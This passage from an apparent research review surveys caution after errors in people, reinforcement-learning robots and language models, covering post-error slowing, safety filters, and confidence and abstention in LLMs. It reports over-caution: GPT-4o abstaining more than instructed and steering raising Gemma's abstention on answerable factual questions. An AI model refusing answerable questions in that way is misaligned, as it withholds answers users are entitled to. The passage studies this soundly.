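In the last row, accuracy returns to its original value because it depends only on v times B, but decisions take 56% longer. Accuracy can therefore stay the same after an error even if caution has increased considerably.

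The pattern of slowing also helps identify its cause. A higher threshold adds the most time on hard trials, where evidence builds up slowly, and lengthens the slowest responses most. Slower accumulation adds the most time on easy trials. If people only started each decision later, all their responses would shift by the same amount and their accuracy would stay the same.

### Moving dots and the monkey brain

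Purcell and Kiani (2016), in *Neural Mechanisms of Post-error Adjustments of Decision Policy in Parietal Cortex*, looked for these patterns in seven people and four monkeys. On each trial, some of the dots on a screen moved in one direction while the rest jumped around at random. Participants reported the direction by looking at one of two targets whenever they were ready, then learned whether they were right. People were right on about 75% of trials and monkeys on about 77%. Direction and difficulty varied independently from trial to trial, so the best strategy was to ignore the last outcome.

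Six of the seven people slowed down after errors, by 117 milliseconds on average, and two of the four monkeys slowed by about 60 milliseconds. To guard against drifts in attention, Purcell and Kiani compared trials after errors only with trials that followed a correct response and came just before an error.

Accuracy hardly changed. The slowing was greatest on hard trials and stretched the longest responses most, as expected from a higher threshold, but a higher threshold alone should also have raised accuracy. The best fit combined a higher threshold with slower accumulation of evidence. Purcell and Kiani had fitted the model only to response times, yet it also predicted how often each participant would be right, which makes the explanation more convincing.

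They also recorded 114 neurons in the two monkeys that slowed down. These neurons are in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region that helps plan eye movements. Their firing climbs during a decision until it reaches a common level just before the eyes move. After an error, the firing started and ended at the usual levels but climbed more slowly.

Part of this change did not depend on the dots, and Purcell and Kiani attribute that part to a weaker urgency signal, an input that pushes every option towards the threshold as time passes. With less urgency, more evidence is needed to reach the threshold, just as if the threshold were higher. The rest of the change came from the firing rate responding less to strong motion in the dots than it had before. Noisier evidence would have fitted the response times equally well, but the recordings ruled it out because the neurons' firing was no more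 variable after errors.

Purcell and Kiani suggest that the extra caution compensates for the loss of sensitivity, so that people and monkeys spend more time after an error just to stay as accurate as they were. But one person and one monkey became faster and less accurate after errors, with lower thresholds as well as lower sensitivity. In the fourth monkey, neither behaviour nor the activity of the 52 recorded neurons changed after errors.

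### How the balance varies

In other tasks the two effects do not cancel. In *The Sustained Influence of an Error on Future Decision-Making*, Schiffler, Bengtsson and Lundqvist (2017) analysed responses from 5,814 visitors to an art exhibition in Stockholm. The visitors looked at six faces at a time and decided whether one had a different expression from the others. They took 453 milliseconds longer on the trial after an error than on the trial after a correct response. Over the next four trials the difference shrank to 143, 99, 65 and 55 milliseconds. Accuracy was 85.8% on the first trial after an error, compared with 92.6% after a correct response, but it recovered on later trials.

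The drift-diffusion model again suggested both extra caution and impairment, but the caution lasted longer. The threshold stayed raised over several trials, while the rate of accumulation dropped at first and then increased. The typical visitor made fewer than two usable errors, so Schiffler and colleagues estimated the thresholds and rates for the whole group, and these results may not describe any one person well.

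*Cortical beta power reflects decision dynamics* (Fischer, Nigbur and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy improved after errors in a study of 863 people. Participants had to identify the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows around it, which pointed the other way on half of the trials. After an error, they slowed by 37 milliseconds. As in the other studies, their decision threshold rose and they accumulated evidence more slowly, but the surrounding arrows also influenced them less. Their accuracy improved only when the arrows conflicted.

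Nearly all mistakes in this task came from conflicting arrows, so the reduced influence of the distractors targeted the main source of error. A higher threshold, by contrast, slows every decision, including the easy ones. People seem able to make both adjustments, but a general rule such as adaptive conformal inference lacks the more specific one.

### When people cannot take more time

When participants can choose when to respond, caution after an error can mask impairment. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, removed that choice. On every trial, a rectangle filled up over two seconds, and participants had to press one of four keys at the moment it was full. The symbol indicating which key to press appeared at a random point during those two seconds, so the experimenters controlled how much time participants had to work out the answer.

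People were less accurate after an error even when they had more than a second to prepare, about twice as long as they typically needed. Adkins and colleagues fitted a model with separate values for how long preparation takes, how much that time varies, and how likely a person is to press the right key once prepared. Errors lowered the chance of pressing the right key once prepared, but had little or no effect on preparation time or its variability. With no pause between trials, that chance was 96% after a correct response and 91% after an error, so the rate of wrong key presses once prepared more than doubled. With a two-second pause, it was 97% after a correct response and 95% after an error.

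Many of the slips repeated an earlier mistake. When people had ample time and still pressed a wrong key, they were more likely to press the same key as on the previous trial if that trial had been an error. A correct response between the two errors largely removed the effect.

Because this experiment measures only accuracy, it has no equivalent of the matched comparison used in the studies of response time. If errors cluster, accuracy is necessarily lower both before and after an error, so a lapse of attention lasting several trials could produce the same result. Adkins and colleagues argue against this explanation because lapses should also make people press at the wrong moment, and mistimed presses were no more common around errors.

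Like Purcell and Kiani, Adkins and colleagues found that errors impair performance, but the two studies differ on how. Purcell and Kiani found that evidence built up more slowly, whereas Adkins and colleagues found that it built up at normal speed but slips were more frequent. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since the dots were hard to see and the symbols were not.

### Caution, surprise and impairment

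Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people slow down after an error. *Testing theories of post-error slowing* (2012), another paper led by Dutilh, lists distraction, time wasted on irrelevant processes, a bias against the response that was just wrong, a less stable bias, and greater caution. In that study, people judged whether strings of letters were words. They were slower and more accurate after errors, and a higher threshold alone explained the results. This is the strongest evidence for the adaptive account, which holds that slowing serves to prevent further errors.

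According to the surprise account, people slow down after errors because errors are usually rare, and any rare event draws attention away from the next trial. Notebaert and colleagues tested this in 2009 by making a task so hard that errors became common. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* reports that people in such experiments no longer slow down after errors, but instead slow down after correct responses, which are now infrequent. A rule that adds caution only after errors cannot explain the slowing after correct responses. The dots experiment offers some further support, since sensitivity fell more after errors on easy trials, where participants would least expect to be wrong.

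A higher threshold after an error could result from surprise rather than adaptive control. Fischer and colleagues point out that a surprising event briefly suppresses movement, so more evidence is needed to trigger a response. The weaker influence of the distracting arrows is harder to attribute to surprise, because surprise should reduce attention to all the arrows equally, including the central one. They conclude that both surprise and adaptive control operate after an error and that, in their task, the net effect was helpful.

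Timing may explain much of the disagreement. According to Pfister, the harmful effects are strongest soon after an error and the helpful ones gradually take over. That fits Adkins and colleagues' finding that slips were more frequent when the next trial began at once. It also fits a follow-up in which Purcell and Kiani varied the pause between trials from 0.35 to 3.2 seconds and found less slowing after longer pauses. After a longer pause, the impairment may have faded before the next decision began, leaving less to compensate for.

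Slowing down is only one form of caution. In *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading*, people could solve each problem in their heads or use a manual aid for part of the work. They used the aid on 28.3% of trials after an error and on 22.5% after a correct response. This change followed errors people made in their heads, but they did not reliably switch methods after an error with the aid. The behavior resembles a system asking for help after failing alone, and it would not show up in response times.

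### Artificial networks that slow down after errors

In 2001 Botvinick, Braver and colleagues published an early artificial system with a built-in rule for caution after errors. It was a small simulated neural network, meant as a theory of the human brain, with one unit for each possible response. The units inhibited each other, and the network responded when one of them became active enough.

The rule depends on what the researchers called conflict, which is large when two incompatible responses are active at once. For a pair of units, it is proportional to the product of their activities. If one unit is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the product is 0.09; if both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. Conflict tends to be high just after an error because evidence for the correct response keeps arriving after the network has made the wrong response. The network therefore has an error signal without outside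 feedback.

High conflict on one trial lowers the starting activity of all the response units on the next. The units then need more input to reach the threshold, so the network responds more slowly and makes fewer errors. In the terms used for learned systems, measuring conflict is monitoring, and lowering the starting activity is control. The researchers chose this rule; the network did not learn it from its mistakes. As Adkins and colleagues note, explanations of this kind predict higher accuracy after errors, so they cannot on their own explain the many experiments in which accuracy stays the same or falls.

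A network can also slow down after errors without any rule for caution. Berlemont and Nadal (2018), in *Perceptual decision making*, simulated two competing groups of neurons that receive a brief inhibitory signal after every decision, right or wrong. The signal clears most of the activity left by that decision, and the remainder affects the next one. Although the threshold never changed and the network got no feedback, it was slower and more accurate after errors, by amounts similar to those in human experiments.

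This result makes slowing down after a mistake weaker evidence that a system monitors its errors. The simulated network has no component that registers an error, yet it would count as cautious by the usual measures. To show that a system responds to the fact that it made an error, an experimenter would have to change the error signal, for instance by telling the system that a correct answer was wrong, and see whether its behaviour changes.

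### Response times of AI agents

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to taking the same measurement on current AI models with their benchmark, *CogArena*. They had agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser, with the images and buttons that human participants use. They ran four inexpensive models from different companies ten times on each experiment and scored whether the results showed patterns typical of people.

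Fernandez and colleagues name post-error slowing as one such pattern and give the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. However, the ten experiments do not include the Stroop task, and the 39 patterns they scored do not include post-error slowing, so the benchmark's published results do not show whether these agents slow down after a mistake. The platform hosts another forty tasks that the paper does not evaluate.

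Seven of the scored patterns concern response time, such as answering faster when a choice is easier. The agents showed them in 30 of 217 testable cases. One of the seven comes from a version of the moving-dots task, where people respond faster to stronger motion. No agent did so in any of the 21 sessions that could test it. This is weak evidence about the models, because the software gave them one still screenshot at a time, and a still image of the dots contains no motion.

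Response time is also a poor measure of how much an agent deliberates. The agents took up to ten times as long as people, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot and return an action for every response. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compared response times only within a session. Trials before and after an error could be compared in the same way, since the browser records the time of every response.

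Such a comparison would need the matched trials that Dutilh and colleagues recommend. Agents often settled into one policy, so their responses on neighbouring trials were more alike than expected by chance. In 23.5% of the tests that Fernandez and colleagues ran on proportions, the correlation between successive trials exceeded 0.3, compared with 1.6% for a program that pressed keys at random. Such clusters of errors could create or hide slowing in an agent, as fatigue does in a person. For a reasoning model, the length of its written working before and after an error would be a more direct measure than response time, because it does not depend on how busy the company's servers are.

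## Experiments on reinforcement learners and robots

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent observes its situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much total reward as possible. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way. Developers also use it on language models, sometimes to improve the confidence that a model states. If a crash or a lost game lowers the reward, the agent has an error signal, but whether it also becomes more cautious depends on the algorithm.

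### Why a penalty does not make an agent careful

In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state),

where γ now stands for a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

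Suppose a delivery robot at a junction values turning left at 4 and turning right at 3. It turns left and crashes, which ends the attempt with a reward of −10. If it moves its estimate halfway to that reward, the value of turning left becomes 4 + 0.5 × (−10 − 4) = −3. Next time it will turn right, just as fast as before and with no extra checks. The values of actions that lead to this junction may also fall over time, but the robot behaves as before in the rest of the building. If it uses a neural network instead of a table of values, it will also lower its estimates for similar-looking junctions, regardless of how well it knows them.

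In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) increased the collision penalty for a simulated four-rotor drone that was learning to fly past an obstacle, but this did not reduce the number of collisions during training. The drone's planner multiplied the penalty by the estimated probability of a collision, so when that estimate was wrongly close to zero, even a large penalty barely affected the planner's choice.

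### Slowing down where predictions disagree

Kahn and colleagues made the drone careful in unfamiliar places by measuring how uncertain its predictions were. In simulation they trained 50 neural networks to predict collisions from a camera image and a planned movement. Each network learned from a different random sample of the drone's experience, so the networks tended to agree about familiar scenes and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If m is the average of their raw scores and s is the standard deviation, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

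1/(1 + e^(−(m + λs))),

where the user chooses λ. Take two scenes with m = −2. With λ = 0, the estimate is 12% for both. With λ = 1, it is 18% if the networks nearly agree (s = 0.5) and 73% if they disagree strongly (s = 3). The planner multiplies this estimate by the square of the speed, so flying half as fast cuts the expected cost of a collision to a quarter.

When the planner ignored disagreement, the simulated drone approached its target speed of 0.5 metres per second but collided at high speed along the way. When the planner included disagreement, the drone collided at lower speeds. When λ was too large, the drone never reached its target speed.

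The drone improved because it slowed down selectively rather than everywhere. Kahn and colleagues checked this by replacing the disagreement term with a constant. Small and medium constants made the drone worse at its task without making it safer, and a large one made it much safer but much worse at its task.

A real drone with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second also had substantially fewer collisions when it took disagreement into account, especially at high speed. However, it took longer to approach its target, and its final performance was below the best possible. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as the ordinary version. The 13% is rough because each version of the car went through training only twice.

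This kind of caution is strongest before any error, unlike post-error slowing in people, which follows one. A crash gives the networks another example to learn from, which tends to make their predictions agree, so the robot learns to avoid that obstacle and can then go faster. In one example, the real drone flew slowly past the obstacle in the first round of training, sped up and hit it in the second, and flew around it at high speed in the third.

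### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that an agent that has learned to avoid a disaster may forget the danger and repeat the mistake. They studied deep Q-networks, which train a neural network on stored experience to estimate the long-term reward of each action. As the agent improves, disasters make up a shrinking share of that experience. Further training still changes the network's estimates for states the agent no longer visits, and no new experience corrects them. Even a large penalty has no effect once the examples that carry it have dropped out of the store.

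Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show this. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. The best policy is to climb and turn back near the top. The agent learned this quickly, but with further training it gradually shifted to always moving towards the top and went over the edge again.

A method called intrinsic fear adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. After each disaster, the algorithm saves the last few states before it in a separate store and keeps them for the rest of training. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the examples of danger never become rare. It outputs a probability F that disaster is near, and the algorithm subtracts λF from the main network's learning target. In the hill game, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per step, so even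 a 10% estimate of danger subtracted 4 points from the target, more than the agent could earn in a single step.

With this addition, the agent stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents kept failing when the algorithm marked only the last five states before a failure as dangerous, because by then they could no longer keep the pole up. Marking 20 states worked better. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the ordinary network more often on its past disasters, but this did not improve on the original algorithm.

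Results were more mixed on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a disaster. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary agent. In *Freeway*, the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to play. In *Seaquest*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher but lost lives about as often as the ordinary one, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

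Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the added penalty can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the loss is at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.04. If the best policy has to pass near danger 2% of the time, the loss could be as high as 0.8, so the method suits tasks that the agent can do well without taking risks. The method discourages everything that resembles the approach to a past disaster, not just a single bad action, but the agent must first experience each kind of disaster.

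### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent could instead be wary of anything that has never happened before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent mathematically and proves theorems about it. The agent considers many models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. Then it chooses the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

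An invented example shows how an error makes this agent more cautious. Suppose it considers three models, β is 0.85, and it then sees a bad outcome that model C made four times as likely as the other two did:

| Model | Probability before | Probability after | Value of a bold plan | Value of a careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

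Before the bad outcome, models A and B cover 90% of the probability, so the pessimistic agent ignores model C and picks the bold plan. Afterwards it has to include C, which lowers the bold plan's worst-case value to 0, so it switches to the careful plan. An agent that maximised the average value would stay with the bold plan, which is still worth 0.62 on average. One surprise can therefore change how the pessimistic agent judges every plan that would go badly under model C.

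Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, an agent with a worst-case value of 0.5 that expects the mentor to earn 0.9 defers 20% of the time. If its worst-case value rises to 0.8, it defers only 5% of the time. It always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

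Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers could not describe that event. For any event that has not yet happened, there is a model that matches the real world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Past experience cannot rule this model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and avoids the event. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, this refutes the model, which then no longer deters the agent.

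To keep the risk low, the agent must plan for some extremely improbable worlds. The risk of breaking a precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the disaster version divided by w. If both c and w are 0.01, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999. The calculations are also intractable for all but very simple sets of models, and the performance guarantee applies only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

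### When a losing agent should change faster

Caution is the wrong response to errors if the current policy is causing them. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed the "win or learn fast" rule, under which an agent makes larger changes to its policy when it is losing than when it is winning. They designed it for games in which the other players are also learning, so the best policy keeps changing.

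In a simple game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the first player averages 0.2 points per round by showing heads and −0.2 by showing tails. The algorithm moves the player's policy towards heads, and the size of the step depends on how the current policy compares with the average of the player's past policies. If the average policy shows heads half the time, its expected score is 0. A current policy that shows heads 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.08, so the player is winning and the algorithm takes a small step. If the current policy shows heads 30% of the time, its expected score is −0.08, so the player is losing and the algorithm takes a large step. The rule compares estimated values, so one unlucky round need not trigger a large change.

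If both players always learn at the same speed, they can keep changing their policies in response to each other without settling. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that in rock-paper-scissors, two agents that used the rule converged to the equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its policy, while two that used the same algorithm with a fixed learning rate did not. The winner's small steps make it more predictable, so the loser can adapt to it more easily. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof of convergence covers an idealised version of the algorithm in games with two players and two actions each.

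Learning faster after a loss is the better response when the loss means that conditions have changed, each loss does little harm, and the agent soon gets another try. A player who responds to losing by changing less will keep losing. This argument fails when an error damages a robot, but the robot can still learn quickly while acting carefully, by revising its estimates by a large amount and then testing them at low speed. Even in games, faster learning is not always best. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a rule called "change or learn fast", which is meant to help self-interested agents cooperate by slowing learning when rewards change unexpectedly and speeding it up when they are stable.

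### Safety margins that grow after errors

Some recent robots become more cautious because software outside the task policy responds to their errors. A safety filter estimates how safe each proposed action is and switches the robot to a backup policy trained for safety if the estimate falls below a threshold. The filter learns these estimates from data, so they can be wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training.

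*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a filter whose threshold depends on recent errors. After each action, ACoFi uses the new observation to recompute how safe the action was. If the first estimate was too high, it records the difference. ACI uses these recorded errors to set a safety margin, just as it sets the width of a prediction set. With a target miss rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05, five or fewer misses in a row at the start are enough to make the margin infinite and force a switch to the backup policy.

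They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles in runs of about 600 steps. The car took 15 to 20 unsafe steps per run without a filter, 1.2 to 4.8 with a fixed threshold and 0 to 2.4 with ACoFi, depending on how much random disturbance they added to its speed and steering. The car reached all its goals in every run, and the added caution made little difference to how long it took.

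In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, safety was much more expensive. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each:

| Control method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 50% target miss rate | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, 20% target miss rate | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 10% target miss rate | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

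Adding the filter cut the number of goals by 80%. Making it respond to errors reduced unsafe steps by a further 61–86% and changed the number of goals much less. The backup policy was in control about as often as with the fixed threshold, so unsafe steps fell mainly because it took over at better times.

However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value fell below a limit, rather than when the car hit something. The filter bases its decisions on the same value, so the unsafe steps it avoided would not necessarily have led to collisions.

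### When the model behind the safety check is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed how this can go wrong. Their robots use a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state in a compressed form. They trained one on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. With the ACoFi filter, the car drove into an obstacle. The filter had learned its safety estimates from the same world model, so its first and corrected estimates were both too optimistic, and the difference between them stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch.

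The UNISafe filter also failed. It uses a group of predictors, much like the drone's collision networks, and treats a situation as unsafe when they disagree too much. On the slippery patch, the predictors were all wrong but still agreed, so this method can miss errors that all the predictors share.

Cao and Bansal measure the error of each prediction as the distance between the predicted state and the state the robot then observes. ACI uses the record of errors to set a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the least safe state and uses that state's safety value to decide whether to switch to the backup policy. The radius is capped to keep the search from extending to absurd states, and it starts at the cap while data are scarce. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in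 time.

Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, it had the fewest failures of all the methods and a similar success rate. When they disrupted the world model, for instance by feeding it old camera images, the filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that did not adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures but often stalled and left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more episodes unfinished, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. That trade can be worthwhile here because a broken vase is worse than an unfinished task.

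A real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin replayed recorded movements 480 times under different filters and conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the filter that did not adapt prevented few of the failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images were out of date, even the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing attempts as the new one. The extra search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

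The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, prediction errors could fall outside the radius on up to 56% of the steps in a ten-second run, and that bound holds with only 75% probability. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. And because the radius grows only after a prediction fails, the filter can help only if a prediction fails before the accident, for example during a few steps on the slippery patch before the obstacle.

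## Experiments on language models: noticing an error while making it, and acting on doubt

A robot can compare each prediction with its next camera image. A language model partway through a maths solution has no such feedback, so until someone marks the answer, it can detect errors only by checking its own work. Some developers rely on this by having the model state its confidence after each step and using software to backtrack or abandon the attempt when the stated confidence falls. This works only if confidence falls when the model makes a mistake and if doubt then helps the model recover. Theron (2026) tested these two conditions separately in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*.

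### Stated confidence at the first mistake

Theron tested four open, non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) on school and competition maths problems. The models made 15,200 attempts, eight at each problem. After every step, they gave their percentage confidence that the step was right and that everything so far was right. Theron analysed only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that the errors came from problems the model was able to solve.

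A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each solution. It had a reference solution but not the percentages. On a benchmark with human labels, it identified the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and wrongly reported an error in 3 of 100 correct ones. In the experiment, it located errors in 2,017 attempts.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed at these errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that far at 4.1% of comparable sound steps, so a drop was only weak evidence of a mistake.

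The percentages predicted errors at close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561. Theron compared only steps with the same number, because every step after the first error counts as off track and later steps are therefore more likely to be wrong. A rule that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, so it predicted errors better than the percentages did.

The models also wrote almost the same percentage for the whole solution as for the latest step, even though the chance of an error somewhere in the solution grows with each step. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole solution has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of being right.

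Theron also tested the "confidence ratchet" hypothesis, that when confidence does dip at an error, it recovers unusually fast, which would hide the mistake from software that monitors confidence. For each dip of at least 10 points, Theron measured the share that the model regained at the next step. A fall from 100% to 80% followed by a rise to 95% counts as 0.75. Across 117 dips, after adjusting for their size and starting level, the regained share was 0.07 lower after errors than in sound solutions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.12. There is no sign of a ratchet, although a small one remains possible. Llama accounted for 88 of the 117 dips, and the other models dipped too rarely to test the hypothesis.

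### What inserted doubt does

In the second stage, Theron supplied the doubt that the models had failed to state. He cut flawed solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each version. The low number did not indicate what was wrong. Half of the runs kept the original instructions, and the other half added a rule to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the solution so far was below 50%. Theron then repeated this with sound solutions cut off at similar points, using only the 95% and 10% tags.

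The table shows how often the continuations ended in the right answer, first with the 95% tag and then with the 10% tag. The last column is the share of flagged steps that must actually be wrong before inserting doubt does more good than harm.

| Model and instructions | After a wrong step | After a sound step | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
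| Qwen, with rule | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama, original | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama, with rule | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral, original | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral, with rule | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, original | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, with rule | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

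Under the original instructions, the 10% tag raised corrections by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The 50% tag produced most of that gain in every model except Llama. A sentence saying that the step contained an error worked better, with correction rates between 13% and 43%. With the rule in place, the number alone worked almost as well as the sentence in three of the four models. The models still left most errors uncorrected.

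Where nothing was wrong, the same doubt cut the share of right answers by 3.5 to 22.8 percentage points, with the largest loss in Llama under the added rule. Theron counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate" as signs that a model was reconsidering. With the rule in place, the 10% tag prompted the models to reconsider about as often after a sound step as after a wrong one. The words appeared in 92.3% of Llama's continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one, and in 83.5% of Phi-4's in both cases.

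### How accurate an error detector must be

Since the models' own percentages do not find the errors, some other detector would have to decide where to insert doubt. Let π be the share of its flags that fall on wrong steps, known as its precision. If doubt gains g points on wrong steps and loses l points on sound ones, the average change per flag is πg − (1 − π)l. This is positive when

π > l/(g + l).

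This formula has the same form as the threshold for acting, c/(b + c), except that the action here is interrupting the model. For Llama under the original instructions, g is 10.2 and l is 13.0, so the threshold is 13.0/23.2, or 56%. Across models and instructions, the threshold ranges from 20.5% to 81.4%. The lowest figure is uncertain because Phi-4's loss under the added rule comes from only 18 sound solutions and could be due to chance.

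Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and a detector catches 80% of the wrong steps. If it also flags 5% of the sound ones, 1,000 steps produce 80 correct flags and 45 false ones. Precision is then 64%, which is high enough that inserting doubt helps Llama overall. If the detector flags 10% of the sound steps, there are 90 false flags, precision falls to 47%, and inserting doubt hurts Llama overall.

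False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of getting through five sound steps without one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. Theron counts the remaining 22.6% as a further loss of 22.6 points, which overstates the damage because a false alarm only sometimes ruins a solution. Even at Llama's largest drop of 22.8 points per alarm, the expected loss is about 5 points.

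Other features of the experiment make the thresholds look lower than they would be in use. The tag always appeared exactly at the error, whereas a real detector may react a few steps late. Theron also chose problems that each model could sometimes solve. If half of the correct flags fell on problems the model could never solve, the average gain would halve, and Llama's threshold would rise from 56% to 72%.

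A developer who does not insert doubt would leave the model's own percentages alone, so those are a more useful baseline than the 95% tag. Against that baseline, the 10% tag gained 1.8 to 21.5 points under the original instructions. Theron did not test the models' own percentages on sound steps, so the loss relative to them is unknown.

### Changing confidence from the inside

Researchers can also lower a model's confidence without adding text to its context. For each token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers subtract the average activations on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence questions to get a direction. They can then add some of that direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, which is called steering.

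Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. They first gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, and measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's chance of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point increase in its first-round confidence. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models.

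The causal test used Gemma, whose activations can be inspected. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A shift in probability between the abstention option and the real answers accounted for about 67% of the effect. A change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for another 26%.

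This is strong evidence of control, but the added doubt was hardly selective. The published rates imply that, per 100 questions, Gemma gave about 50 right and 43 wrong answers under high-confidence steering, and 20 right and 14 wrong answers under low-confidence steering. Moving from high to low confidence therefore removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Gemma's confidence was already a poor predictor of whether its answers were right (AUROC 0.62), and steering raised or lowered that confidence without making it a better predictor.

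Instructions could also change when the models abstained. When GPT-4o was told to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was more cautious than instructed. When it was 80% confident in its answer, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The same instructions had little effect on Gemma until Kumaran and colleagues reworded them.

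### Checking a finished answer

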